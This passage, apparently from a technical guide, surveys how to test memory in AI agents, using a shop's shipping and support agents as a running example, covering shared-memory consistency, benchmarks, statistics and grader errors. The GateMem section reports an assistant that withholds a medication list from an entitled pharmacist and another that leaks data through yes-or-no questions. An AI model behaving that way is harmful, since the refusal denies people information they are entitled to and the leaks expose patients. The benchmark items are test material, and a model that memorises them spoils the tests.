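Looking everything up does not work either, because some information exists only in memory. *Recall or Recheck?* (2026) gives agents tasks on a mobile phone without telling them whether the answer is in memory or on the device. On tasks that required past information, two strong models, Qwen3.8-Max and Gemini 3.7 Flash, consulted both sources at least 98% of the time. A smaller model, UI-Venus-2-9B, checked only the device in 22% of these tasks and failed all of those. Keeping the memory up to date until the test improved results on current facts but worsened them on past ones. Neither effect would have been clear from the overall score, which changed by less than three points.

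An agent may also apply a correct, current memory where it doesn't belong. *MemSyco-Bench* (2026) includes tasks in which a remembered preference should have no influence, for example because the question is about an objective fact or another person. It also includes tasks that require personalization, so an agent can't do well by always using its memory or by never using it. The shop's test should likewise include the order for the sister's vase, where the shipping agent has the customer's address, 8 Harbour Road, in memory but should put 3 Orchard Way on the label.

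## Testing memory shared between agents

The tests so far cover one agent at a time. The shop's two agents work at the same time, often for the same customer, and a memory store that passes every earlier test can still fail when one agent reads or writes while the other is halfway through a task.

### Five timelines

Suppose the shop keeps one note per customer in shared memory, a store that several agents read from and write to. On Thursday the note reads "Deliver to 12 Mill Lane", and both agents read it at 10:00:00. The support agent learns that the customer has moved and saves "Deliver to 8 Harbour Road" at 10:00:20. The shipping agent, which has seen a lot of glass in past orders, adds a packing instruction to the text it read and saves "Deliver to 12 Mill Lane. Pack glass in a double box." at 10:00:30. This overwrites the new address, and neither agent gets an error. Database engineers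 call this a lost update.

A stale read can happen even when only one agent writes to the store. The shipping agent reads the address as Mill Lane at 10:00:00 and takes 40 seconds to process the order. The support agent changes the address to Harbour Road at 10:00:20, and at 10:00:40 the shipping agent prints a label for Mill Lane. The store has the correct address, but the parcel goes to the wrong house. *Verified Detection and Prevention of Concurrency Anomalies* (Khan, 2026) describes an agent that reads a trip date of 14 June, spends several seconds drafting a flight booking, and submits it after the user has moved the trip to 21 June. Ordinary programs usually act within milliseconds of reading, whereas a language model may take seconds or minutes. *CoAgent* (2026) adds that a value stays in the agent's context window after it is read, so later steps treat it as current.

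If agents add entries instead of overwriting them, the store can hold contradictory facts. For example, at 10:00 the support agent adds "Deliver to 8 Harbour Road". At 10:05 a returns agent, working from an old order, adds "Address confirmed: 12 Mill Lane", so the newer entry is the wrong one.

A memory can also reach the wrong agent. Suppose a support agent saves a note for the accounts staff that a customer's card was declined. The shipping agent later searches for anything unusual about the order, finds the note, and copies it onto the packing slip.

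In the last timeline, the customer mentions on Monday that they might stay with a sister. On Tuesday one agent summarizes this as "Customer is staying at 3 Orchard Way" and doesn't record where the statement came from. On Friday the shipping agent finds the summary and has no way to discover that it began as a guess.

*Governed Shared Memory for Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Margalit, Cohen-Inger and colleagues, 2026) lists stale information, lasting contradictions, leaks and untraceable facts as the main failures of shared memory. Nobody knows how often these happen in real products, and Khan calls finding production records of them an open research question. In Khan's tests, stale reads affected 1%, 35% or 100% of sessions, depending on whether Khan had designed the workload to produce few or many. But Khan did reproduce a silent lost update in deer-flow, a widely used agent application from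 ByteDance, using the project's own test.

### Guarantees and how to break them

Consistency is the set of rules for when, and in what order, other agents can see one agent's writes. The rules matter because a store often has several copies, or a search index that a background job updates shortly after each write. Here are four standard guarantees, each with a sequence of events that breaks it.

| Guarantee | Meaning | Events that break it |
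|---|---|---|
| Read your writes | An agent can always find what it has saved | The support agent saves Harbour Road, searches a second later and gets Mill Lane |
| Monotonic reads | After seeing a newer version, an agent never gets an older one | The shipping agent reads Harbour Road from one copy of the store, then Mill Lane from another |
| Monotonic writes | One agent's writes take effect in the order it made them | The support agent saves 8 Harbour Road, then corrects it to 18. A background job applies the correction first, so the store ends up with 8 |
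| Causal order | An agent that sees a write also sees the writes that led to it | The support agent saves Harbour Road. A planning agent reads it and saves "Use Quayside". The shipping agent sees Quayside but still sees Mill Lane |

Testing these requires the store to log a version number with every read and write, so that software can search the log for the forbidden sequences. The test also has to time its searches correctly. Margalit and colleagues first measured how long a new memory takes to become visible in their service, MemClaw, by saving many facts and then running all the searches. They measured a delay of tens of seconds, which grew with the number of searches because most of it was time the searches spent waiting in the test's own queue. When they saved one fact at a time and searched for it immediately, the first search found the fact in all eight cases, with a median delay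 of 0.83 seconds, about the time one search takes.

A store can satisfy all four guarantees and still lose the new address in the first timeline. Causal order applies only when one write follows from another, and the two agents wrote without seeing each other's changes. To prevent lost updates and stale reads, the store must also check that what an agent read is still current when the agent saves or acts.

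### A partial formal model

In March 2026, Yu, Ni and colleagues wrote in *Multi-Agent Memory from a Computer Architecture Perspective* that nobody had formally defined consistency for multi-agent memory and that no framework existed to detect violations. They divided the problem into two parts: when and in what order writes become visible, and how an agent should reconcile conflicting or outdated records when it reads them.

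Khan's June 2026 paper covers much of the first part, and Ding and colleagues call it the first formal consistency hierarchy for systems of several language-model agents. Khan treats each operation as a read, a long period of generation, and a write. The paper then defines five levels, each of which rules out one more kind of failure than the level below:

| Level | Additional failure it rules out |
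|---|---|
| L0 | None |
| L1 | An agent writes from a value that changed while it was generating |
| L2 | An agent keeps work that depends on a plan another agent has withdrawn |
| L3 | The effects of tools occur in the wrong order |
| L4 | An agent plans to use a tool that is no longer available when it acts |

A computer checked the proofs that each level is achievable and strictly stronger than the one below. Khan also proved that the detection software finds every failure that fits the definitions and nothing else. The order of the levels is a practical choice, one of 24 possible orders. In a live test with three families of models, L2 prevented the failure in all 120 sessions in which a supervising agent withdrew a plan. L3 and L4 have run only as code under artificial schedules. L1 protection added only about 8% to token use on one workload when the software checked for changes at the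 end. Locking entries while an agent worked multiplied token use by 1.6 to 2.3.

The model assumes that the same input always produces the same output, which isn't true of most language models in use. An agent that read the new value might by chance write the same thing as one that read the old value. The model also compares exact values in a single store, so it doesn't cover conflicts of meaning, such as when one agent saves "12 Mill Lane" as the address and another saves "has left the old flat" under "remarks".

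There is still no comparable theory for reconciling such records, the second part of the problem Yu and colleagues described. According to *MemTX* (July 2026), existing memory systems settle competing writes by keeping the last one or having a model merge them, with no formal rule about what other agents may see in the meantime.

### Silent overwrites

In *S-Bus*, Khan (2026) had four agents write to the same entry at once under the common rule that the last write wins. In all 20 trials, at least one agent's work was lost without an error.

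S-Bus is software between the agents and the store that logs which version of each entry it delivered to each agent. When an agent tries to save something, S-Bus checks whether any entry that agent read has changed since. If one has, it rejects the write, and the agent has to read again and redo the work. In Khan's example, two agents read a database description that specifies PostgreSQL, and a third changes it to SQLite. The first two would then save work for the wrong database, but S-Bus rejects their writes and they correct the work.

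Khan ran the same workload on S-Bus and on two established databases, PostgreSQL and Redis, configured to make equivalent checks. Together they rejected 427,308 conflicting writes and let none through. An ordinary database could therefore provide this protection, but S-Bus does so without requiring agents to declare what they read.

Its log is incomplete because an agent that reuses text already in its context window sends no request. Within a single step, the log captured 26.1% of the entries an agent referred to. Over a whole session, it captured 99.8% of the entries that agents reported using. But the agents over-reported, and Khan estimates the true coverage at under 70%.

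Keeping every write can also make the result worse. When several agents wrote text into one shared entry, a model grader found contradictions in 100% of the results with S-Bus and in 85.6% with last-write-wins, where overwriting had removed some of the contradictory text along with other text. When each agent wrote to its own entry, S-Bus made no difference to how coherent the results were. For the shop, this suggests that a stale write to the address field should fail, while free-text notes from several agents need a step that merges them.

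### Searching during an update

One search of a memory service often involves several reads from different databases, and an update can happen between those reads. Qiu and Chen (2026), in *Read Boundaries in Agent Memory*, tested this in two memory services, Cognee and Hindsight. In one case, Cognee returned an old passage placing a person in Seattle along with a new fact placing the same person in San Francisco, both from the same document.

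Qiu and Chen sent Cognee about 20 searches a second for a minute while changing one source three or four times, and repeated this ten times. Conflicting versions came back in 199 of 12,010 searches (1.7%) when the updates were spread out, and in 284 of 12,010 (2.4%) when they came in a burst. That is about seven conflicting results per update, so each update left roughly a third of a second in which a search could go wrong. A shop whose agents search every few seconds would rarely search in that window, and an ordinary test would probably miss the fault. Qiu and Chen therefore also paused a search halfway, let the update proceed, and then finished the search. This produced a conflict in all 20 histories they tried. Repeating the search didn't help, because the second search also returned conflicting versions in all 20.

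Each of two remedies worked on all 24,020 searches run with it. One is a lock that makes updates and searches wait for each other. The other is a counter that changes with every update, so the software can discard any search during which it changed. Compared with the lock, the counter raised the 95th-percentile response time for searches by 290 milliseconds but lowered it for updates in a burst by 109 milliseconds. Making all reads in Hindsight use the same database snapshot removed the mismatch in ten controlled comparisons.

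When the researchers deliberately made Cognee's updates fail partway, an unprotected search sometimes returned complete new content while the official record still held the old version. The protected versions refused to answer until an update had succeeded. In all 80 runs with a deliberate failure, the first retry repaired the store. An agent in the shop therefore has to handle a refusal sensibly, for instance by waiting instead of printing a label from an address in its context window.

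### Old text in the context window

An agent can work from an old copy of the data in its context window even when the store itself is consistent. *When Agent Context Goes Stale* (Liu, Fang and Qian, 2026) describes an agent that maintains a shop's software. The agent reads a file that sets free shipping at orders of 100 or more, and someone then lowers the threshold to 50. When asked whether an order of 60 qualifies, the agent says no because it is still using the old threshold.

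The researchers call an observation stale if it is still in the context but rereading the source would return something different. To test this, they gave an agent 40 questions and a folder of documents in which they had altered a key sentence. As soon as the agent read the altered sentence, the software restored the original, so the agent could answer correctly only if it stopped relying on what it had read. With unaltered documents, all three models answered all 40 questions correctly. The table shows how many they answered correctly with altered documents.

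| What the agent gets after the change | Claude Sonnet 5 | GLM 5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20 | 15 | 24 |
| A notice that the file changed | 26 | 23 | 31 |
| A tool showing the change, which it must use before answering | 36 | 31 | 38 |
| Concord | 40 | 40 | 40 |

Concord, the paper's own system, links each piece of text in the context window to its source. When the source changes, Concord either corrects the text or removes it and tells the agent to reread the file. Concord used fewer tokens than the other three options. A notice alone helped only if the agent acted on it. With GLM 5.2, the agent was right in 17 of the 18 cases in which it reread a file after a notice, and in 6 of the 22 in which it didn't.

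The 40 tasks are constructed, and the prototype detects only changes that agents make through one editing tool. Concord also doesn't correct summaries, plans or decisions that the agent has already made from the old text.

### Fresh memory and an outdated plan

Chen, Wang and Brinton (2026), in *Fresh Memory, Stale Plans*, studied this last problem when one agent acts on another's plan. Suppose a planning agent reads the customer's address on Thursday morning and saves "Put the lamp on Friday's Mill Lane van". At noon the support agent saves the customer's new address, Harbour Road. On Friday the shipping agent retrieves the newest versions of the plan and the address, but it follows the plan, which was based on the old address, and sends the lamp to Mill Lane.

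Chen and colleagues therefore distinguish two ways for an action to be current. For each input x that the action depends on, such as the address, H(x) is the newest version, held by whichever agent is responsible for it. C(x) is the version that the acting agent has, and F(x) is the version from which the plan was made. Then, for every x,

$$\text{observation-current: } C(x)=H(x)\qquad\qquad\text{derivation-current: } F(x)=H(x)$$

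The shipping agent's action is observation-current because the agent has Thursday's new address, but it isn't derivation-current, because the plan was based on the old one. The reverse can happen too, if the planner used the new address and the shipping agent's own copy is out of date.

In 30 runs without any checks, only 3 acting agents had an outdated requirement, but 28 of the plans were based on the first version of the requirement. In 15 of those runs, the agent had the revised requirement and still took the wrong action.

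Chen and colleagues then tested whether S-Bus would detect the problem. It detected all 30 changes when the same agent planned and acted. After a handoff, it detected none of the 30, because the acting agent had read only the new requirement and S-Bus's log for that agent did not include the old one. When the application also passed along the versions that the planner had read, S-Bus detected all 30. The checking code was the same in both tests, so the difference came entirely from whether S-Bus had a record of what the planner had read.

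The paper's own system, PlanFence, stores that evidence with the plan as links to the exact input versions the planner used. Before an important action, it follows the links, requests the newest version of each input, and requires F, C and H to agree. If they don't, it allows one new plan and then blocks the action. PlanFence detected the conflict in 29 of 30 trials, and the other trial failed to start.

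In 30 live workflows with five agents, PlanFence completed every task, as did a version that kept all the records in one central store. A system that only refreshed the agent's memory completed none, but that comparison was weak because the system refreshed the memory after the agent had chosen its action. When Chen and colleagues refreshed it beforehand, the agent chose correctly in 28 of 30 tasks, but none succeeded because a second agent that checked the work still had the old requirement and reversed the action.

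#### When to check and when to announce

Checking inputs just before each action costs messages. The alternative is constant synchronization, in which the system announces every change to every agent. Chen and colleagues compare the two by data sent. Let ρ be the number of changes per important action, N the number of agents, and c_h the size of one announcement. Each action depends on d inputs, the system checks them ν times, and one check of one input takes c_r + c_e bytes (a fixed part and a part for the version number). Checking sends less data when

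$$\rho>\rho^*=\frac{\nu\,d\,(c_r+c_e)}{(N-1)\,c_h}$$

Suppose the shop has five agents, an announcement takes 300 bytes, and a check takes 600. Each action depends only on the address, which the system checks once before and once after making a new plan. Then ρ* is (2 × 1 × 600)/(4 × 300), or 1. If there are four changes per action, announcing them takes 4 × 4 × 300 = 4,800 bytes per action and checking takes 1,200. If there is one change for every ten actions, announcing takes 120 bytes per action and checking still takes 1,200. With twenty agents, ρ* falls to about 0.2 because each announcement has to reach more of them. With five agents and four inputs per action, it rises to 4.

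The formula counts only bytes, but measured delays followed the same pattern. Under recorded mobile-network conditions, the delay per action from announcements grew from 52 to 1,196 milliseconds as changes became 64 times more frequent, while PlanFence's delay stayed between 143 and 237 milliseconds. Chen and colleagues recommend announcements at up to about one change per action and checking above that. A customer's address rarely changes between planning and delivery, so announcements would use less data for the shop. They would need to arrive immediately, though, because some outdated actions went through when the researchers delayed them.

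PlanFence depends on the application to record which versions each plan used and to declare which inputs matter, so it would miss a change to an undeclared input. An input can also change between the check and the action, which happened once in the live tests. If inputs keep changing, the system may never act. With two relevant changes a second and two seconds to make a new plan, PlanFence blocked all 30 trials.

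### Access checks, corrections and sources in one service

Margalit and colleagues tested MemClaw while it was running as a commercial service. Four groups of six agents belonged to one organization, and each group saved secrets that the other groups weren't supposed to see. Every agent then tried to get every secret, both by searching and by asking for the memory by its identifier.

The identifier route was missing an access check. An agent without permission to read other groups' memories requested one and got it. The service correctly identified the agent but checked only that it belonged to the right organization. The developers fixed this the next day, and in a repeat test none of 36 such requests succeeded. Searches also returned secrets from other groups in 72 of 164 cases (44%). The researchers ran these searches with a key with access to the whole organization, so the figure may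 overstate what an agent with its own key would see.

The researchers tested corrections by saving pairs of contradictory facts. When the service accepted both, it marked the older one as outdated in all 90 cases. But a duplicate filter rejected 206 of the 400 writes as too similar to existing memories, so they never reached the component that handles contradictions. For example, "Deliver to 8 Harbour Road" is very similar to "Deliver to 12 Mill Lane", as Yadav's similarity measurements would predict. Some of the rejected writes were exact repeats in the test data, and the researchers couldn't separate these from genuine corrections. They suggest checking for contradictions first whenever a memory has a clear subject and property, such as a customer's address.

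MemClaw did well at recording sources. The testers saved 50 chains of four memories, each linked to the one before, and traced every chain back to its start with the right author at each step. Each lookup took about 0.3 seconds. However, the test software, ArgusFleet, wrote the links itself, so the test shows that MemClaw keeps provenance, the record of who wrote a memory and what they derived it from, once someone supplies it. It doesn't show whether a language model would record the link in the summary about Orchard Way. The researchers built both MemClaw and ArgusFleet, and they didn't compare MemClaw with any other service.

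### Sharing what is needed and nothing else

A memory that an agent is allowed to read may still be wrong for its task, so access rules alone aren't enough to determine what it should see. *CoMemBench* (Zhao, Kong and colleagues, 2026) uses 800 workflows to test both whether an agent is allowed to read a memory and whether the memory suits its task. The workflows involve operating software tools, repairing code, researching questions in documents, and proving mathematical statements. Each has about ten steps, and agents have to pass results from one step to the next.

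Every workflow has a clean run and a polluted one. In the polluted run, the tester adds one wrong item to what a particular agent receives and changes nothing else. The item might be an outdated version, a result about a different object, an unchecked result, or a finished action that looks unfinished. In the shop, it could be another customer's address in the shipping agent's notes.

The sharing score is the fraction of agents that succeed once the agents before them have finished correctly and passed on their results. The isolation score is the fraction of agents successful in the clean run that still succeed when the wrong item is present.

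To compare kinds of memory, the researchers kept the model (Qwen3.8-27B), the tools and the division of work the same. The table gives sharing and isolation scores in percent for three of the four kinds of work.

| Memory | Tools: sharing | Tools: isolation | Code: sharing | Code: isolation | Research: sharing | Research: isolation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Private to each agent | 84.0 | 97.1 | 89.5 | 89.4 | 83.9 | 60.9 |
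| Full context for all | 86.7 | 72.4 | 89.1 | 71.9 | 88.6 | 80.6 |
| Shared RAG | 86.4 | 70.6 | 90.8 | 73.9 | 88.4 | 75.0 |
| Mem0 | 85.5 | 86.3 | 89.6 | 89.1 | 84.7 | 73.9 |
| A-MEM | 86.6 | 87.9 | 88.4 | 63.9 | 85.6 | 71.9 |
| PlugMem | 85.1 | 90.0 | 88.9 | 91.3 | 83.9 | 52.9 |

On tool use and code, giving agents more information made them much easier to mislead with a wrong item. Isolation scores were 25 points higher with private memory than with full context on tool use, and 17 points higher on code. Mem0 scored only slightly below private memory on isolation for code. But shared material also helped agents finish code workflows. They finished none with private memory, 2% with Mem0, 16% with full context and 18% with shared RAG.

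The pattern reversed in Research, where full context scored highest on isolation and private memory scored near the bottom. Zhao and colleagues don't explain this. It may be because the isolation score includes only agents that succeeded in the clean run, so each row covers a somewhat different set of cases.

The sharing scores hardly differ between kinds of memory, probably because the software passes on the required results in every setup, including private memory. The comparison therefore tests the effect of sharing additional information, but barely tests whether a memory system could find the required results by itself.

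Most workflows were also too hard for the agents. No agent completed a mathematics workflow with any of the six kinds of memory, and at most 4% of tool workflows succeeded, so the scores for individual steps are more informative than the completion rates.

### Usefulness, permission and deletion together

*GateMem* (2026) tests shared assistants in simulated hospitals, offices, schools and households. It scores whether the assistant answers people who are entitled to the information, withholds it from people who aren't, and forgets what a user has asked it to forget. It scores all three because an assistant could avoid leaks by refusing every question. The benchmark has 91 histories, each with about 13 people who share one assistant, and 2,218 test questions. The assistant receives the messages in order and knows who is asking.

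If U is the share of legitimate questions that it answers correctly, A the share of access tests that it fails, and F the share of deletion tests that it fails, then

$$\text{score}=U\,(1-A)\,(1-F)$$

An assistant that refuses everything scores 0 because its U is 0, and one that answers everyone scores close to 0 because its A is near 1. The table shows results for the hospital histories with GPT-5.4, in percent.

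| Memory | Correct answers (U) | Access failures (A) | Deletion failures (F) | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole history | 91.4 | 10.4 | 2.3 | 80.1 |
| Plain retrieval | 64.8 | 25.0 | 7.9 | 44.7 |
| Retrieval with access rules | 37.1 | 10.9 | 4.0 | 31.8 |
| A-MEM | 65.7 | 24.0 | 6.8 | 46.6 |
| Mem0 | 38.1 | 28.1 | 5.6 | 25.8 |

Adding information about the requester and the access rules to retrieval more than halved access failures, but the assistant answered far fewer legitimate questions. In one example, it denied a pharmacist access to a patient's medication list that the pharmacist was entitled to see. On the office histories, the same method scored slightly higher than using the whole history (57.0 against 56.5), because using the whole history led to access failures in a third of those tests.

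Many leaks were indirect. For example, a relative asked whether a patient's chart was the dermatology one or the one about a sexually transmitted infection. The assistant labeled its reply as redacted but still confirmed which chart it was. Yes-or-no questions also revealed deleted information. In the shop, a tester should ask both "What was the old address?" and "Was the old address on Mill Lane?" after the deletion.

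Giving the model the whole history worked best partly because the histories are short. Each has about 223 messages averaging 23.5 tokens, or roughly 5,200 tokens, which fits easily in any current context window, but several years of a shop's messages would not fit. Still, the model made fewer mistakes about permissions when it could see all the relevant messages. Like MEME, the benchmark scores only what the assistant reveals.

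### What these tests leave out

Most of these tests cover either the timing of reads and writes or the meaning of what is stored, but not both. S-Bus, PlanFence and the experiments on Cognee produce real collisions between reads and writes, but software detects the conflicts by comparing versions. In CoMemBench the tester inserts the wrong item, and in GateMem the messages arrive one after another, so neither shows what happens when two agents save statements that conflict in meaning at the same moment. There is a similar gap in tests of deletion. GateMem has a single assistant with a single memory, and none of these studies deletes something from a shared store while another agent still has it in its context window or in a plan.

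Nearly all the agents in these studies also cooperate and follow the rules. Chen and colleagues assume that whoever is responsible for an input reports its version honestly, and Margalit and colleagues note that their probes weren't adversarial.

Tests of complete teamwork are closer to real conditions but don't isolate memory. *MAC-Bench* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has 48 business and software tasks in which several lines of work depend on each other and change the same resources. The best team of agents and the best single agent each completed three. A task can fail because of a stale read, a bad plan or a programming error, and the score doesn't distinguish between them.

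The shop can cover the gap in deletion with its own small test. The tester pauses the shipping agent after it reads the old address, Mill Lane, but before it prints anything. The support agent saves the new address, Harbour Road, and the customer asks the shop to erase the old one. The tester then resumes the shipping agent and checks for Mill Lane on the label, on the packing slip, and in whatever the agent saves to the shared store when it finishes.

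## Choosing controls, sample sizes, graders and cost measures

Suppose the shop's developers run every test from the earlier sections on a new memory system and it passes 84% of the cases. They can't decide whether to buy it from that score alone. The language model may have guessed some answers, a faulty grader may have accepted wrong ones, and plain retrieval might pass 86% at a small fraction of the cost.

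### Four controls

A control is another run of the same test that changes only what the model gets to read. The cases, the model, its instructions and the grader stay the same.

| Control | What the model reads | Explanation it rules out |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | Only the current request | The model guessed, or found the answer somewhere else |
| Needed evidence | Only the messages that the answer depends on | The model can't do the task even with a perfect memory |
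| Full history | Every earlier message | The history is so short that nobody needs to select from it |
| Plain retrieval | The best-matching original chunks, up to the number of tokens the memory system supplies | Ordinary search would have done as well |

A model without memory should fail nearly every task in a memory test. On PersonaMem-v2, GPT-5.6 Luna scored 28.5% with no history, so the best memory system gained only about 17 points. For tasks with tools, MERIT's automatic leak check tests whether a model can succeed without memory.

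The needed-evidence control can also show whether a memory system loses accuracy when it writes memories or when it searches them. *LazyMem* (2026) reproduces a three-stage test of this from *AMA-Bench*. A model answered 46% of questions correctly from the original text containing the evidence, 27% from the memories that the system MemoryBank had made of that text, and 26% with MemoryBank's own search. Nearly all of the loss therefore happened during writing. HippoRAG2, another system, lost 9 points in writing and 16 in searching.

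This control is only a rough ceiling. On 100 LongMemEval questions, the model answered 82% correctly from the labeled evidence and 93% from the larger version of LazyMem's selections. The labels cover only the messages somebody judged necessary, but neighboring messages can help too.

Jiang and colleagues suggest reporting the memory system's score minus the full-history score, a difference they call the context saturation gap. They advise against treating a small gap as failure, since a system that only matches the full-history score may still be cheaper or easier to update.

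Plain retrieval needs the sensible settings described earlier and the same reading budget as the method it is compared with. In *LazyMem*'s comparison on LongMemEval, the answering model read 1,731 tokens per question from Mem0 and 14,628 from a search that returned 50 messages. On LoCoMo, it read 8,881 from Mem0 and 3,834 from the search. A fair test runs both methods at the same budgets, such as 2,000, 5,000 and 10,000 tokens. The shop should choose the settings for every method on one set of histories and report scores on another.

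All of this testing has to use the model that the shop will deploy. When Jiang and colleagues ran the memory system Nemori on LoCoMo, it scored 0.781 with GPT-4o-mini and 0.447 with Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open-weight model. The share of badly formatted output during memory operations rose from 18% to 30%.

### How many cases

With 20 scenarios, one case moves a score by 5 points. If a system passes 10 of them, its true pass rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 28% to 72%. To compare two systems with true pass rates p₁ and p₂ on separate sets of cases, each system needs about

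$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\,\big[p_1(1-p_1)+p_2(1-p_2)\big]}{(p_1-p_2)^2}$$

Detecting a difference between a system that scores 50% and one that scores 60% takes about 385 cases per system (7.84 × 0.49/0.01). The 7.84 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 keeps the chance of a false alarm at 5% and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference between 50% and 55% takes about 1,560 cases per system.

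Giving both systems the same cases reduces the number. Some cases are easy for every system and some are hard for every system, and these reveal nothing about which is better. A paired comparison ignores them and looks only at cases that one system passes and the other fails. If d is the share of such cases and δ is the difference between the two pass rates, then

$$n=\frac{7.84\,(d-\delta^2)}{\delta^2}$$

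If the systems disagree on 20% of cases and their scores differ by 10 points, the shop needs about 150 cases. If their results were unrelated, systems scoring 50% and 60% would disagree on half the cases, and the formula would again give about 385. Pairing helps because the results usually are related, which is why CoMemBench pairs its clean and polluted runs.

On LongMemEval's 500 questions, SimpleMem correctly answered 40 that plain retrieval got wrong, and got 60 wrong that plain retrieval answered correctly. If the two methods were equally good, a split at least this uneven would happen about 6% of the time. If they disagreed on 20% of questions, as they did here, reliably detecting a true difference of 4 percentage points in accuracy would take about 970 questions.

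### Resampling by history

These formulas treat cases as independent, but questions about one conversation often succeed or fail together. If a system loses a customer's Thursday session, it gets every question about that session wrong. LoCoMo's 1,540 usually scored questions come from only ten conversations, as *When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* (2026) notes. If each history has m questions and ρ measures how alike their results are (0 for unrelated, 1 for identical), n questions are worth about

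$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With 154 questions per conversation and a ρ of 0.05, which is an assumed value, LoCoMo's 1,540 questions are worth about 178. The same 0.05 would cost the shop much less if it wrote 50 histories with four questions each, since its 200 questions would still be worth about 174. New histories are therefore a better investment than more questions about old ones.

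To get a range for the difference between two systems, the tester resamples whole histories:

1. Run both systems on every history, and average any repeated runs of the same case.
2. Draw 50 histories at random from the 50, allowing repeats, and keep all the cases that belong to each one.
3. Calculate the difference between the two systems on this draw.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 ten thousand times and report the middle 95% of the differences.

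If that range includes zero, the test hasn't shown which system is better. Resampling single questions instead of whole histories would make the range too narrow whenever a history has several questions. In LongMemEval each question has its own history, so the two methods give the same result. *LazyMem* used this paired resampling on 40 LongMemEval questions and found that removing one needed message lowered accuracy by 59.5 points, with a range from 42.8 to 74.2. Forty questions were enough to exclude zero because the effect was so large. With only ten histories, as in LoCoMo, even resampling by history tends to give ranges that are too narrow.

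### What graders get wrong

Some papers score answers with F1, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. F1 is 2PR/(P + R), where precision (P) is the share of the answer's words that are in the reference and recall (R) is the share of the reference's words that are in the answer. If the reference is "8 Harbour Road", the correct answer "It should go to 8 Harbour Road" has a precision of 3/7 and a recall of 1, so its F1 is 0.60. The wrong answer "18 Harbour Road" has a precision and recall of 2/3, so it scores higher, at 0.67.

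*When Does Belief-Based Agent Memory Help?* scored the same answers with F1 and with a model grader, and the averages differed by 27.5 points. Jiang and colleagues compared F1 with a model grader that used three sets of instructions, from the MAGMA, Nemori and SimpleMem projects. The table gives the scores on LoCoMo.

| System | F1 | MAGMA's instructions | Nemori's instructions | SimpleMem's instructions |
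|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAGMA | 0.467 | 0.670 | 0.741 | 0.665 |
| Nemori | 0.502 | 0.602 | 0.781 | 0.649 |
| MemoryOS | 0.413 | 0.553 | 0.589 | 0.552 |
| A-MEM | 0.116 | 0.480 | 0.512 | 0.482 |
| SimpleMem | 0.268 | 0.294 | 0.298 | 0.289 |
| MemSkill | 0.082 | 0.221 | 0.220 | 0.127 |

The lower four systems rank in the same order under all three sets of grading instructions, and Jiang and colleagues conclude that model graders are the more reliable choice. But the top two swap places, with Nemori and MAGMA each ranking first under its own instructions. Several of these researchers also built MAGMA. Nemori's score moved by 18 points even though its answers stayed the same. SimpleMem's instructions also accept dates that are a day or two off, which would be a bad rule for a shop that promises delivery on a certain day.

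One audit of LoCoMo found its grader too lenient, and another found its grader too harsh. *LazyMem* reports the second, in which three people checked every grade that DeepSeek-V4-Pro had given on LoCoMo and LongMemEval under the benchmarks' official instructions. On LongMemEval, 34 of 1,300 grades were wrong (2.62%), about half too harsh and half too lenient. On LoCoMo, 294 of 3,768 were wrong (7.80%), and in all but one the grader had rejected a correct answer, for example because the answer was "3" and the key had "3 weddings". The errors didn't affect all systems equally. Before correction, a system called NanoMemory scored 0.68 against 0.67 for a 20-message search, but after correction it scored 0.72 against 0.74.

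Penfield Labs' *We audited LoCoMo* (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini as a grader, using the instructions from published evaluations, including the generous rule about answers on the same topic. The testers wrote deliberately wrong answers to all 1,540 questions. The grader caught about 89% of specific errors, such as a wrong name or date, but accepted 62.81% of vague answers that identified the topic and missed every detail. A memory that had reduced "Harbour Road" to "the customer gave a new address" would often pass.

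Grading errors also hide differences between systems. If a system's true accuracy is a, and the grader accepts a share s of right answers and a share f of wrong ones, the reported score is

$$\text{score}=s\,a+f\,(1-a)$$

If a grader accepts 95% of correct answers and 30% of wrong ones, systems that are 60% and 70% accurate will score 69% and 75.5%. The 10-point gap shrinks to 6.5 points, and detecting it with different test cases for each system takes about 740 cases per system instead of 353.

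The shop can estimate s and f by having two people mark a few hundred answers, including vague and outdated ones written for the purpose. It should also keep every grader response. *Is Complex Agentic Memory Always Needed?* reports that its raw grader responses are unavailable, which limits what others can check. Where possible, the shop should use ordinary software instead of a model grader, for example to compare the address on a label with the correct one.

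### Errors in the answer key

Even a perfect grader gives wrong scores when the reference answers are wrong. Penfield Labs found 99 errors in LoCoMo's 1,540 answers, or 6.4%. One answer is "Ferrari 488 GTB", but the conversation mentions only "this beauty" and the caption describes a red sports car. The model name appears in a stock-photo search term that memory systems never receive. Another 24 questions attribute a statement to the wrong speaker. *LazyMem*'s annotators separately found 19 wrong answers in 314 questions, about 6%. *From Unstructured Recall to Schema-Grounded Memory* (2026) adds that some questions have no answer in the conversation, and that users have reported wrong labels in LongMemEval too.

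Even careful human graders can repeat an error in the answer key. *Locomo-Plus* (2026) describes a question whose reference answer is the Sunday before 25 May 2023, although the dialogue points to a Saturday. When a system answered Saturday, two human graders marked it wrong, while the model grader followed the dialogue and marked it correct. Human graders therefore need the source messages as well as the answer key.

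Some answers in LoCoMo's key are wrong, so a system that answered every question correctly would score about 93.6% if the grader followed the key strictly. Some published scores are higher, which means that either the system gave some of the key's wrong answers or the grader accepted answers that contradict the key.

### The dispute between Mem0 and Zep

In April 2025 Chhikara and colleagues at Mem0 reported a LoCoMo score of 65.99% for Zep, a competing memory service, and about 68% for the graph version of Mem0. Zep replied in *Lies, Damn Lies, & Statistics* that Mem0 had set up Zep wrongly. According to Zep, Mem0 had given both speakers the user role, which Zep is designed for only one person to have, and had put dates in the message text instead of the field Zep uses to reason about time. Zep also said Mem0 had run searches one after another, which made Zep look slow.

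Zep first claimed that its system scored 84% on LoCoMo when set up correctly. *ATANT v1.1* (Tanguturi, 2026) quotes a Mem0 co-founder's reply from May 2025, which said that a LoCoMo score must be calculated by dividing the number of correct answers in the first four categories by the number of questions in those categories. The fifth category contains questions with false premises, and 444 of its 446 reference answers are blank. Tanguturi, who promotes a competing benchmark, also found that a scoring program in Mem0's code marks every reply to a question with a blank reference answer as wrong, whether the reply is a correct refusal or an invented answer.

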